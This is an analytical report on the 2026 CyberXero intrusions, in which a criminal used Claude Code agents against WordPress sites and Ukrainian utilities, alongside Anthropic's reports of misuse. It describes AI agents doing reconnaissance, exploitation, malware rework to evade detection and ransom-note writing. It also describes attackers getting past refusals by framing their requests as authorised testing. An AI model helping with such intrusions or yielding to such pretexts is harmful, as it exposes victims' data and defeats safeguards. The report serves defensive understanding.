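# How CyberXero used Claude Code in its 2026 WordPress intrusions

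## Coding agents, access brokers and WordPress sites

In October 2026 the security firm SOCRadar described a Russian-speaking criminal, codenamed CyberXero, who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into websites and organisations. CyberXero had been active since at least July. According to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026), the intruder reached the administration panels of 429 sites running WordPress, the most common software for building websites, and copied more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations. SOCRadar classes CyberXero as an initial access broker, someone who breaks into systems and sells the access to other criminals. Criminals were doing this long before language models existed, so the case is interesting for how much of the labour Claude Code took over and whether that made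 the intrusions cheaper.

### How an agentic coding tool works

Claude Code is a program, built by Anthropic for software developers, that takes tasks in ordinary language and carries them out on a computer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as a layer around a Claude model, where the model does the reasoning and the layer supplies tools for searching and editing files, running commands and looking things up on the web. Claude Code can run any command that the user could type.

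A coding agent works in a loop. The user states a goal, the model issues a command, and the program runs it and returns the output, which the model uses to choose the next step. This continues until the model judges the task finished. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a piece of software. Without being told which file is at fault, the agent runs the tests, uses the error messages to find the source files involved, reads and edits them, then runs the tests again. One request can set off dozens of such actions. The user can interrupt at any point, and depending on the settings, the program either requires the user's approval before acting or relies on an automatic check to block the riskier commands.

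Without tools, the same model can only return text. Someone using a chatbot for advice has to type each command it suggests, copy the error message back and ask what to do next. Doing every step by hand is tolerable for one website but unworkable for a thousand.

A script has the opposite strengths. It is a fixed list of instructions that a computer can run against thousands of sites in minutes for almost no money, and criminals have scanned the internet this way for decades. But when a site responds in a way the script's author did not foresee, the script fails or moves on. An agent is slower and more expensive per step, but it can base each step on the result of the last one.

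In practice, scripts and agents are used together. Anthropic documents a feature called dynamic workflows, in which Claude writes a script that then starts many agents. Ordinarily the model decides what to do turn by turn, but in a workflow the script controls the loop and the branching. This suits jobs that repeat the same step on many items, such as changing 500 files. It also makes an attacker's logs harder to interpret. A burst of identical actions within seconds looks like the work of a script, but an agent may have written that script, or the criminal may have written or downloaded it.

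One person can also run many agents. Claude Code lets a user define specialised agents, which Anthropic calls subagents. Each is a copy of the model with its own instructions, permitted tools and context window (the text that a model can take into account at one time). It does one kind of task and returns a summary to the main conversation. A subagent is easy to set up. The user needs only a text file with a name, a description and some instructions, which Claude will write on request and the user can keep for later projects. SOCRadar counted 51 specialised agents in CyberXero's setup. If these were subagents, the number indicates how many kinds of work the operator had prepared for, but it is weak evidence of how many agents were running at any moment.

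Anthropic offers several ways to run agents side by side. In one, the user hands off independent tasks and checks back later, using a single screen that lists every session and marks those that need an answer. Another splits one large job among 5 to 30 subagents. Running several agents at once multiplies the use of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies meter their models, though a user can send simple tasks to a cheaper model. The operator writes the instructions once, but each further target requires more tokens and more of the operator's attention. Of these two, attention is the one that agents could plausibly reduce.

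Claude models refuse many requests for help with break-ins, and CyberXero got round those refusals.

By default, Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result in plain text files on the user's machine so that developers can return to earlier work. Anyone who obtains those files can read what the operator asked for and what the agent did in response. SOCRadar found AI session logs among CyberXero's working files, in a directory the attacker had left open to the internet.

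### What an access broker sells

Access brokers sell working access to computer systems, such as a valid password, an administrator account, or a file hidden on a server that accepts commands. Their best-known buyers are ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. *SocGholish* (Kreza, 2025), an analysis for the security company Darktrace, describes ransomware operations that increasingly divide the work among specialists. Brokers gain the initial access, other criminals supply the programs that bring further malware onto the machine, and a third group takes over once inside.

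Outsiders seldom see access being sold. CloudSEK's *Access for Sale* provides indirect evidence of such sales from an exposed server belonging to a high-volume broker with links to Russia. The broker had broken into organisations in more than a dozen countries, including schools, hospitals, banks and government bodies. In several confirmed cases, ransomware groups claimed the same victims within weeks, and CloudSEK concludes that the broker was supplying them. The evidence is circumstantial, since two criminals can exploit the same weakness independently, but coincidence becomes less likely as the number of matching victims grows. Some sellers are more open. The threat-intelligence firm Dataminr reports that a group calling itself xpl0itrs, a regular on criminal forums in English and Russian, announced upcoming sales of access to several organisations in June 2026.

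A broker can rarely tell in advance which targets will let an intruder in, or which of those buyers will pay for, so it makes sense to try a great many, spending little on each, and sort the results afterwards. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) documents an operator, also a user of Claude Code, who did this. The operator scanned millions of targets and confirmed a little over 900 successes, fewer than one in a thousand, then triaged the victims and checked the stolen data. At that rate, income depends on the number of attempts, so anything that reduces the time or money spent on each attempt, or on sorting, is valuable. Access can also stop working before it is sold, because the owner may fix the flaw or change the password, so a broker has reason to keep finding more.

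SOCRadar found that CyberXero was running an automated campaign against WordPress sites and online shops worldwide, alongside a manual campaign against Ukrainian energy companies and other critical infrastructure, for which it picked targets by hand.

### Why attackers go after WordPress in bulk

WordPress is free, open-source software for publishing and managing a website. Its share of all websites was 38.4% in late November, nearly five points lower than a year before, according to *WordPress Drops To 38.4% Of The Web* (Southern, 2026). Other counts are lower. GravityKit's *WordPress powers 30% of the web in 2026* (2026) reports 30.36% for October, using data from HTTP Archive, a project that regularly crawls the web. HTTP Archive counts each subdomain as a separate site and leaves out sites with very little traffic. Even so, its sample of roughly 8.5 million sites contains more than 2.5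 million that run WordPress, and the runner-up, Shopify, has a share of only about 5%. The low-traffic sites that HTTP Archive leaves out are also useful to criminals, and owners may look after them least.

Sites on the same version of WordPress run the same core code, so an attack that works on one will probably work on many others. *Hacker wipes Romania's entire land registry database* (Cimpanu, 2026), a July 2026 issue of the security newsletter *Risky Bulletin*, reported a flaw of the most serious kind in WordPress itself, which let an attacker run code on a site without logging in. Most sites also use plugins, add-ons from outside developers that bring flaws of their own. A plugin flaw affects only the sites that have installed the plugin, but there can still be many of them. WPRiders' *Authentication Failures Are the New XSS* (2026) describes one, made public in May, that exposed 200,000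 sites. CyberXero's bulk campaign relied on flaws that were already public, at least one of them in a plugin.

Publicly known flaws stay useful to attackers because site owners patch at different speeds. A company with its own technical staff may install a fix within hours, while a restaurant with no such staff may never hear of it. W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of WordPress* (2026), a survey from 11 August, shows this unevenness, with 55.4% of WordPress sites on version 7, 37.3% on version 6, and about 7% on older versions. The survey separates sites only by major version, and a site on version 6 can still receive security fixes, so these figures don't measure how many sites are vulnerable.

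Attackers try to break into WordPress sites before slower owners install security fixes. SiteGuarding's *WordPress Security* (2026) reports that WordPress released a fix on 28 October 2026, and that within a day Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, had blocked 62,969 attempts to exploit the flaw. Many of those attempts may have hit the same sites, and both companies sell protection against such attacks. Even so, the count suggests that attacks begin too soon for owners who update only once a month.

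### Administration panels and web shells

The owner of a WordPress site controls its content, users and software from the administration panel. An intruder with full rights there can rewrite pages, create accounts, lock the owner out and read much of what the site stores about its customers. The intruder can usually also install plugins, which are code that runs on the web server, so control of the panel often gives control over what the server does for the site.

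The value of access to a site's panel varies enormously. A small club's panel may lead only to a list of members, while a shop's may lead to orders and payment data. SOCRadar believes CyberXero's bulk campaign was after such data as well as the access itself. Attackers can also use a site with nothing worth stealing to target its visitors. *100+ Ukrainian Websites Hacked to Install Lunex Stealer with ClickFix Lure* (Waqas, 2026) describes hijacked sites that showed visitors a fake security check to install a program that steals browser passwords, login tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. Attackers can use any hijacked site this way, whatever software runs it.

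A web shell is a file that an intruder plants on a web server to send it commands later. Its main advantage over access to a panel is that it keeps working after the owner changes the password or fixes the original flaw, until somebody finds and deletes it. A broker can also pass it on to a buyer easily.

### Four stages of an intrusion

Figures in cases like this one can refer to scanning, confirmed access, continued access or exfiltration, which are easily confused. Scanning means checking from outside whether a target runs software with a known flaw, without entering the system. Most scans do not lead to a break-in. Confirming access means getting in and having proof of it, such as a successful login. Keeping access means leaving a way to return, such as a web shell or an extra account. Exfiltration means copying data out of the victim's system without permission.

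Each stage usually leaves far fewer targets than the one before. In the single automated run that SOCRadar analysed, 4,708 scanned targets yielded 429 confirmed panels and 32 web shells. The 628,000 records belong to four organisations in Ukraine and don't measure what happened on the 429 WordPress sites.

The later stages can also take a long time. Ukraine's State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP) writes that attackers increasingly treat a compromise as a foothold for further operations. In some incidents it saw them return to systems they had already broken into, perhaps to check whether the old passwords still worked and whether the owner had fixed the flaw. Attackers may therefore still sell or use their access to a victim that shows no sign of theft today.

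A coding agent probably helps more at some stages of an intrusion than at others. Scripts already handled scanning well because the work is uniform. Breaking into sites that differ from one another takes some adjustment each time, so an agent that can read an unexpected error and try something else could save a person considerable time. Planting the same file on many servers is uniform work too, so scripts can handle it. Exfiltration varies by victim, because a person or an agent has to look through an unfamiliar system and work out what is worth taking. Its results are also the hardest to count, since one person can appear in many records and one record can hold anything from an email address to a full customer file.

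## What the attacker's exposed server showed

On 6 October 2026, SOCRadar published its analysis of the folder of working files that CyberXero had left open to the internet. The Hacker News summarised the technical findings six days later. Дунаев (2026) gave a fuller account of the Ukrainian victims in *Утечка данных 628 тысяч украинцев* ("Data leak of 628,000 Ukrainians"), written for the news site Glavpost, and called the discovery almost accidental.

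### What the folder held

The folder was the live working directory of the Linux computer CyberXero used to run the attacks. According to The Hacker News, it held AI session logs, configurations for the AI agents, exploitation toolkits, reconnaissance results on targets, scripts with access tokens in plain text, and data copied from victims. An access token works like a password between programs. Scripts usually also identify the machines they connect to, so these scripts probably helped SOCRadar trace the rest of CyberXero's equipment.

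SOCRadar had evidence from the attacker's server, whereas investigators normally start with the victim's. A victim's web server logs the requests it receives, but a request can look the same whether a person, a script or an AI agent sent it. The session logs from the attacker's server matter most here because they record each request, command and result.

The other files are weaker evidence about who did what. Stolen data in an attacker's folder is strong evidence of theft, but a copied customer table doesn't show who copied it. An attacker may download an exploitation toolkit and never use it. An agent's configuration contains instructions written in advance, so it shows what CyberXero wanted the agent to do but not whether the agent did it.

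The folder also gives a lopsided view because it came from the machine on which Claude Code ran, and Claude Code records its work in much more detail than a person typing commands or clicking through a website does. Much of the work on CyberXero's other servers may be missing. Such a folder will therefore tend to show a lot of Claude Code's activity, even if Claude Code did a modest share of the work. However, session logs preserve failures that a boastful criminal would leave out. Дунаев reports that the model several times refused malicious tasks, such as installing a backdoor, a hidden way back into a system.

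### Eight nodes and two campaigns

SOCRadar reconstructed a network of eight connected machines or services, each with its own job. Besides the workstation, CyberXero had a provisioning server for setting up other machines, staging servers that held malicious programs ready for delivery, a scanner that looked for promising targets, and infrastructure for making money from the results. Claude Code may have helped configure some of this. The operator still had to obtain the servers and keep them running, an expense that a better coding agent would not remove.

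CyberXero ran both of its campaigns from this equipment at the same time. The automated campaign, against WordPress sites and online shops, relied on known flaws, so CyberXero didn't need an AI model to find new ones. The Hacker News had reported growing exploitation of some of these flaws in July, the earliest month to which SOCRadar traces CyberXero's activity.

SOCRadar describes the attacks on Ukrainian energy companies and other infrastructure as a "curated, manual campaign", in which CyberXero studied its targets in depth and exploited them by hand. One target was a heating provider in Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city. CyberXero also scouted seven energy and utility companies, but SOCRadar could not confirm that it breached any of them. Дунаев writes that the seven included Ukraine's national grid operator and largest private energy group.

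Outside Ukraine, SOCRadar confirmed break-ins in Poland, China and the Netherlands, and its report mentions more than 40 organisations in all. That number isn't comparable with the 429 WordPress panels, which came from one automated run, because it includes organisations that came up anywhere in the operation, apparently including some that CyberXero only scouted. A single organisation can also own several sites.

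### What CyberXero used AI for

SOCRadar says Claude Code and its 51 specialised agents handled scanning, exploit chaining, reconnaissance and post-exploitation. Exploit chaining means combining weaknesses so that each makes the next one exploitable. Post-exploitation is whatever an intruder does after getting in, such as looking for valuable data or moving to other machines on the same network.

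These tasks make up most of an intrusion, so it is hard to tell from the list what Claude Code contributed. Taking part in scanning, for example, could mean running the whole scan unaided or only reading a scan and suggesting which site to try next. Дунаев lists only the search for targets and reconnaissance. This may be a journalist's abridgement for the general public, or it may be closer to where the agents did most of their work. SOCRadar's longer list is still the better guide to what CyberXero had set them up to do.

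The count of 51 agents isn't very informative either. Agents are easy to set up, so creating 51 could have taken an afternoon or weeks of careful preparation. It would be more useful to know how many sessions each agent took part in and how often a person had to step in.

Besides Claude Code, CyberXero ran PentAGI, an open-source AI agent for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), on a separate server. Companies pay for such tests on their own systems, but the same software can be used to attack other people's. CyberXero connected PentAGI to Cobalt Strike, an attack toolkit that long predates coding agents, and used it to generate payloads (programs an attacker runs on a victim's machine) and carry out tests.

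PentAGI used a model through an AI provider's API, which lets outside programs use the provider's service. The Hacker News does not name the provider in its description of this setup. If it was Anthropic, Claude models had a larger part in the operation than the use of Claude Code alone would suggest; otherwise, some of the AI work did not involve Anthropic. PentAGI's results should be counted separately from Claude Code's in either case, because they are different programs.

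PentAGI's presence also matters for judging uplift, which depends on what the criminal would have used instead. CyberXero already had PentAGI, a free-to-download AI agent built for breaking into systems, running on its own server. Without Claude Code, the operator could have used PentAGI for at least some of the work. CyberXero kept both, which suggests that Claude Code did some things better or more conveniently, though the operator may just have been trying out whatever was available.

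The available accounts do not break down the agents' work by campaign, and the labels "automated" and "manual" do not show that the AI ran one and a human the other. "Automated" may mean only that a script was at work, and "manual" may mean that a person chose the targets and directed each step while Claude Code did much of the reading and searching. Each power company's systems are different, and a person needs many hours to study them. An agent might therefore have saved more labour in the manual campaign than in the automated one, where scripts had already removed most of the work.

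### One automated run

SOCRadar analysed a single automated run against 4,708 targets. The run yielded 429 panels (9.1% of the targets) and 32 web shells (7.5% of the panels, or 0.7% of the targets). CyberXero planted the web shells within 61 seconds.

A success rate of 9.1% is very high for a bulk attack. The operator in *Bissa Scanner Exposed* had fewer than one confirmed success per thousand targets. The two operators attacked different targets in different ways, but selection probably explains much of the gap. CyberXero had a scanner for identifying targets of interest, so the 4,708 sites may already have been a shortlist of those that seemed to run vulnerable software. In that case, the 9.1% mostly reflects how good the shortlist was. The rate can't be used to estimate how many WordPress sites worldwide could be compromised.

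This was also one run out of an unknown number, and an analyst may well choose to describe the most complete or most successful one. CyberXero's total over three months could be far above 429 panels, and its average success rate far below 9.1%.

The word "confirmed" also needs some care, because SOCRadar took the figure from the attacker's files and so started with what CyberXero's own tools recorded. Such tools can mistake an unexpected page for a successful login, or count a decoy site that security researchers set up to let intruders in. SOCRadar may have checked some of the panels itself. Correcting these errors would probably lower the figure somewhat without changing the overall picture.

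The drop from 429 panels to 32 web shells has several possible explanations. CyberXero may have tried all 429 and succeeded with only 32, because many hosting companies stop site owners from adding files through the panel. The operator may have stopped the run early. Or CyberXero may have wanted web shells only on the more valuable sites, since a broker can sell access to a panel without one. Only the last explanation involves judgement. If a model looked through 429 panels and picked out the 32 worth keeping, it did work that a simple script could not have done and that would have taken a person days. But a script that tried the same thing on every panel could also have ended up with 32 web shells, without any use of AI.

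The timing also suggests that a script planted the web shells. The 61 seconds cover only the shells, and 32 in that time is about one every 1.9 seconds, which is too fast for anyone working by hand. It is probably also too fast for a single agent deciding on each step, because a model usually takes several seconds per step, and planting a file and checking that it works can take more than one. A script working down a list, spending a second or two on each site, would produce almost exactly the pace that SOCRadar reported.

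Thirty-two agents working in parallel, one per site, could also match that pace, since each would have a full minute, but this would be an odd way to spend money on such uniform work. The model's refusals also weakly suggest that agents didn't do it. The model had refused to install a backdoor at least once, and a web shell is a kind of backdoor, but CyberXero also found ways round refusals. Most plausibly, a prepared script planted the web shells. This is an inference from the pace and the nature of the task, since The Hacker News describes the run only as a "single automated execution".

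Claude Code may still have written that script, or adapted one from a public toolkit. It would then have saved the operator programming work before the run, and CyberXero could reuse the script on every later target. An agent that made decisions at each site would need more of the model's time for each further site, and perhaps less of the operator's. The 61 seconds fit a reusable script better than an agent making decisions at each site.

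SOCRadar's files could probably settle whether Claude Code started a script or agents handled the sites separately. If it started a script, its session log should contain one command followed by a long list of results. Separate agents should have left an exchange for each site. The times when the web shells appeared would also help, because a script working down a list leaves fairly regular gaps, while parallel agents finish in clusters.

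### The 628,000 records

The stolen records came from four Ukrainian organisations, which SOCRadar did not name. By far the largest share came from the Kharkiv heating provider. Дунаев reports 564,073 subscriber records, and Пушкар (2026), in *Витік даних 628 тис. українців* ("Data leak of 628,000 Ukrainians"), reports 564,000 subscribers. Both journalists got their figures from SOCRadar, so their agreement only rules out a copying error.

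Дунаев also reports 213,340 entries from the heating provider's login logs. Together with the subscriber records, these come to more than 777,000. The total for all four organisations is only 628,000, so it must exclude most or all of the log entries. If it excludes all of them, the heating provider accounts for about 90% of the total, and the other three organisations for roughly 64,000 records between them.

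The subscriber records contain personal data, including home addresses and account numbers. The log entries contain dates and IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. A fraudster who knows a person's address and account number can pose convincingly as the heating company and demand payment for an invented debt. SOCRadar also warned that names and home addresses together could expose people to risks other than losing money. It had found no sign that anyone had sold or published the data.

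The number of people affected may differ from the total, because a heating account is usually for a home, where several people may live, and someone who owns two flats may have two accounts.

The number mainly reflects the size of one utility's customer base, not how much work the theft took. Once an intruder can read a customer database, copying half a million rows may take no more effort than copying five hundred. If CyberXero had failed at that utility, the total would have been about a tenth as large, with nearly the same labour and the same 51 agents and eight nodes.

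### Whether Claude Code stole the records

Some coverage gave the AI a more direct role. The headline of Paganini (2026), *CyberXero Used 51 AI Agents to Steal 628,000 Ukrainian Records*, presents the agents as the means of theft, but the summary below it describes them only as supporting the attacks. Jungco (2026), in *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Ukraine Data Theft*, is vaguer about what Claude Code did but still places it in the theft. The Hacker News headline more carefully describes Claude Code as used in a campaign and attributes the theft to the campaign.

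SOCRadar found that about 90% of the records came from the heating provider. That company was a target of the manual campaign, in which SOCRadar describes exploitation by hand. It is less clear which campaign reached the other three organisations, but even if the automated one reached them all, it would account for only about a tenth of the records.

Claude Code may well have helped with the Kharkiv theft. SOCRadar lists reconnaissance and post-exploitation among the agents' tasks, and post-exploitation includes finding a customer database inside an unfamiliar system. An operator with Claude Code open on the workstation would have had good reason to use it there. But this is a guess about one break-in, based on a general description of the operation. The table sorts the main results by who or what SOCRadar credits, according to press reports of its findings.

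| Result | Credit | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance, exploit chaining and post-exploitation in general | Claude Code | Tasks of the 51 agents, with no count attached |
| Payloads and tests through Cobalt Strike | Other tools | PentAGI, with a model from an unnamed provider |
| Choosing and exploiting the Ukrainian energy and utility targets | People | Claude Code may have helped with reconnaissance |
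| 4,708 targets scanned | Not stated | The agents had scanning tasks, but CyberXero also had a separate scanner |
| 429 panels confirmed | Not stated | An automated run, by script or agent |
| 32 web shells planted | Not stated | The pace suggests a script, which Claude Code may have written |
| 564,073 Kharkiv records copied | Not stated | Part of the manual campaign |
| About 64,000 other records copied | Not stated | The campaign is unclear too |
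| Break-ins in Poland, China and the Netherlands | Not stated | No breakdown by tool |

SOCRadar does not state what part Claude Code played in any of the counted results. It does list kinds of work that Claude Code did, and there is good reason to believe this, since the firm had the session logs. But the logs of one operation, even if published in full, could not show how many of the panels, web shells or records CyberXero would have obtained without Claude Code.

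### Who CyberXero is, and what others have confirmed

SOCRadar describes CyberXero as Russian-speaking and financially motivated. The claim about language most likely rests on the session logs, which preserve what the operator typed. Speaking Russian is weak evidence of nationality, because millions of people outside Russia speak it, including many Ukrainians. It is even weaker evidence of whom a person works for.

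The financial motive has more visible support. CyberXero had infrastructure for making money from its break-ins, and the automated campaign sought payment data. The choice of Ukrainian targets fits that motive less well, because in wartime the grid operator and the largest private energy group would interest the Russian state at least as much as they would an ordinary thief. Both explanations could be true, since a broker who works for money can sell to a government or to someone acting for one. But SOCRadar found no sale of the stolen data, and Дунаев writes only that the group was apparently preparing access for resale. The label "initial access broker" is therefore based on how the operation was set up.

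It is also unclear how many people were involved. Дунаев calls CyberXero a group, while The Hacker News uses "threat actor", a term that security firms apply to both individuals and teams. If one person ran a worldwide campaign and a hand-run campaign at the same time while looking after eight nodes, Claude Code and the other tools were probably saving a great deal of labour. The same output would be much less remarkable from a team of five.

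By 13 October neither the affected companies nor Ukraine's cybersecurity agencies had commented publicly. Some Ukrainian outlets identified two of the scouted companies as Ukrenergo, the grid operator, and DTEK, the private energy group, but Дунаев found no official confirmation from either. The silence is weak evidence either way, because a utility in a country at war has reasons not to disclose a breach, and a company that CyberXero only scouted may have had nothing to announce.

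The public account therefore depends on one firm's reading of one folder. SOCRadar sells threat intelligence and benefits from a striking discovery. The news reports all draw on its work, so they don't independently confirm it. The evidence for the theft is stronger than the evidence for the division of labour, because SOCRadar found the data among the attacker's files. Criminals sometimes keep or resell data from older leaks, but the login logs make it easier to test whether that happened here. The logs could not have been copied before their latest entry, and the company could compare them with its own records.

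SOCRadar judged that the campaign was still running when it published its findings, which fits with CyberXero still using the folder. Publication gave the operator a good reason to close the folder and replace the servers, which would make any later attacks harder to connect with CyberXero and even harder to study from the attacker's side.

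## How Anthropic responded and what its own reports show

Anthropic appears to have made no public comment on CyberXero. By early December 2026, two months after SOCRadar published its findings, no press statement, notice to victims or announcement of closed accounts had emerged. Anthropic may have closed accounts or alerted the authorities without telling the public. It usually publishes misuse cases in batches, months apart, so a report on this one could still appear.

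On 8 October, two days after SOCRadar's analysis came out, Anthropic launched a programme to support defenders, but this is not evidence that it acted against CyberXero. A company can hardly set up such a programme in two days, and *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) presents it as a long-term effort for defenders in general. CyberXero had scouted Ukrainian power companies, and part of the programme does bring AI models, on-site engineers and threat research to the people who protect power grids and water systems.

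Anthropic's last large misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), appeared on 10 September, too early to draw on SOCRadar's work. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberXero was active by July at the latest, so the report could have included it. The closest match is an attacker that Anthropic calls GTG-50020. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for those it catches abusing AI.) Like CyberXero, GTG-50020 speaks Russian, works for money and has used PentAGI or something like it. But many criminals share those traits, and GTG-50020 targeted hotel-booking platforms, financial technology firms and AI companies. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel, so it may also have known about CyberXero and left it out.

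SOCRadar judged that the campaign was still running in October. If Anthropic had closed any of CyberXero's accounts by then, that had not ended the campaign.

### Bans and safeguards

Anthropic's usage policy restricts cyber activity, and the company bans accounts that break these restrictions. It has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for doing so between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat-intelligence team.

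Of these accounts, 67.3% had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). An attacker can make a tool once and use it on many victims, so this kind of help mostly reduces the work of setting up an operation. The figure may overstate how common toolmaking is, because a request for malware is easier to recognise than a request to sort a list of websites, and the 832 accounts are only those that Anthropic caught.

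It is also hard to tell how much misuse Anthropic missed. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the September report gives no broader figures on how much misuse Anthropic detects. The 832 bans don't measure this either, since one person can hold several accounts.

Anthropic's models refuse some requests themselves, and the company adds classifiers, programs that sort activity into acceptable and suspect. After studying the banned accounts, it updated the classifiers to pick out the highest-risk users and extended its probes, detectors that typically read a model's internal activity. It had concluded that orchestration, meaning how users organised the AI's work, now separated high-risk users from low-risk ones, rather than technical skill. Such detectors might flag a setup like CyberXero's 51 specialised agents, although honest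 developers build elaborate setups too.

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic had already been widening access for security teams, as described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Anthropic now checks who the customer is before granting fuller access, rather than relying on the model to judge from the conversation alone.

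This came too late to affect anything SOCRadar found, and it might not have stopped CyberXero anyway. It is unclear which Claude model CyberXero used. In the cyber cases that Anthropic published in September, the attackers used its less powerful model families, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. The less powerful families are still on sale. Safeguards on the strongest model do little to stop an attacker who can use a weaker one, and CyberXero may not have needed the strongest for its bulk campaign, which relied on flaws that were already public.

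### The 2025 cases

Anthropic had reported criminal use of Claude Code more than a year before SOCRadar did. Its August 2025 threat report described an extortionist it calls GTG-2002 (Anthropic, 2025). According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude*, the attacker used Claude Code for reconnaissance, password theft, data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude wrote the ransom notes and analysed stolen financial data to help set the ransoms, which ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and tightened its filters.

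GTG-2002 is a clearer example than CyberXero's WordPress intrusions of an agent reducing the work each additional target takes. Without an agent, a person has to read each victim's finances and judge what it can pay, because no ordinary script can do it.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the other 2025 case, an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, that the company detected in mid-September. Claude Code carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to a summary by the training company AI CERTs, which adds that some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), writing about what appears to be the same case, says 80–90% of the process was automated, with people handling quality control and minor adjustments.

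The share of steps an AI agent performs is a poor measure of the labour it saves. An agent may run a hundred small commands while a person spends an afternoon on one decision, and a script could have run many of those commands without any AI.

### The September 2026 report

By September 2026, Anthropic was describing this way of working as widespread. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) summarised the findings as showing that humans often oversaw operations rather than carrying them out themselves.

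One group, GTG-20006, mainly targeted Ukraine. Anthropic considers it a Russian espionage operation and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard. Martin explains that Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The only public links between GTG-20006 and CyberXero are the Russian language and an interest in Ukraine.

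GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, defence and intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

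Anthropic reports that the group used AI at every stage. AI agents helped to find targets, set up infrastructure, carry out parts of the intrusions and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The agents also checked whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malware, and reworked it when they had. A human still made each targeting decision, but otherwise mainly refined the instructions behind the workflows as needed.

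When a security company learns to recognise a piece of malware, the attacker normally has to pay somebody to change it. If AI agents can make the changes quickly, each new detection costs the attacker much less. Anthropic concludes that AI has, "at least in theory", shifted this cost back onto defenders, but it gives no figures for how long the constantly reworked malware stayed hidden.

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. It doesn't explain how it detected the group or give a percentage for Claude's share of the work in this case. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July, which gives some outside support for the intrusions themselves, but Anthropic is the only public source for how much Claude did.

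The other main cyber cases vary more in who the attackers were than in how they worked. Some attackers combined Claude with other AI models, so the table describes AI's overall role.

| Group | Targets | AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, suspected Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations | Work at every stage, including upkeep of malware | Chose each target and refined the workflows |
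| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective | Software providers and their customers, an airline, an energy company and others | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Often set only general goals |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations | Reconnaissance and round-the-clock research into new flaws | Development work and some hands-on intrusion |
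| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminal | Booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | Parallel reconnaissance and attacks, some unsupervised | Defined the scope for each target |
| GTG-50029, French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, at least 14 of them breached | Wrote tools, reviewed code and ran sub-agents | One person directed the campaign |

GTG-50014 is the best comparison for an access broker, because its members searched widely for ways in and some of them resold access. One affiliate first broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. It then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, covering the systems of over 40 companies. Anthropic writes that AI agents did nearly all of this work. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the group and helped victims deal with the damage.

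The hacktivist, GTG-50029, used methods closer to CyberXero's. This attacker also broke into WordPress sites and planted a web shell, but used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw. The exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a single user, who breached at least 14 of 42 organisations. That is a lot for one person, and Anthropic would have had difficulty detecting a second person who never used the accounts.

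Anthropic also argues that autonomy lowers the skill and labour that each campaign requires while leaving the possible gains about the same, so targets that were once barely worth attacking become worthwhile, which would suit an access broker well. It supports this claim with breaches that took two or three hours and with individual operators who handled dozens of victims in parallel. These examples show that attackers with AI can work fast, but not how fast the same people would have been without it, and skilled intruders were sometimes quick before coding agents existed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, because a striking case is good publicity for both the power of its models and the vigilance of its staff.

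One of its caveats is that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step. The theft from the Kharkiv heating provider, part of CyberXero's manual campaign, may well fit that pattern. Greater autonomy can increase the number of victims without increasing the damage to each one.

### Telling a tester from a thief

A penetration tester and a thief do much the same things, often with the same software. The tester's work is legal because the owner has given permission, usually in a contract that the model has no way to verify. A user can describe such a contract or paste in a forged one. According to The Hacker News, CyberXero presented its work to the model as authorised testing.

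Safeguards can also be sensitive to wording. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, tested Mythos as an early partner and found that the same task could produce "completely different outcomes" when its framing or context changed, according to the blog post *Claude Mythos*. A system that reacts to framing will sometimes refuse an honest tester who explains the task badly and help a criminal who explains it well.

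Even knowing who a user is may not be enough to tell an attacker from a legitimate security researcher. One attacker in the GTG-50014 cases claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. A background check might have found a record of useful security research.

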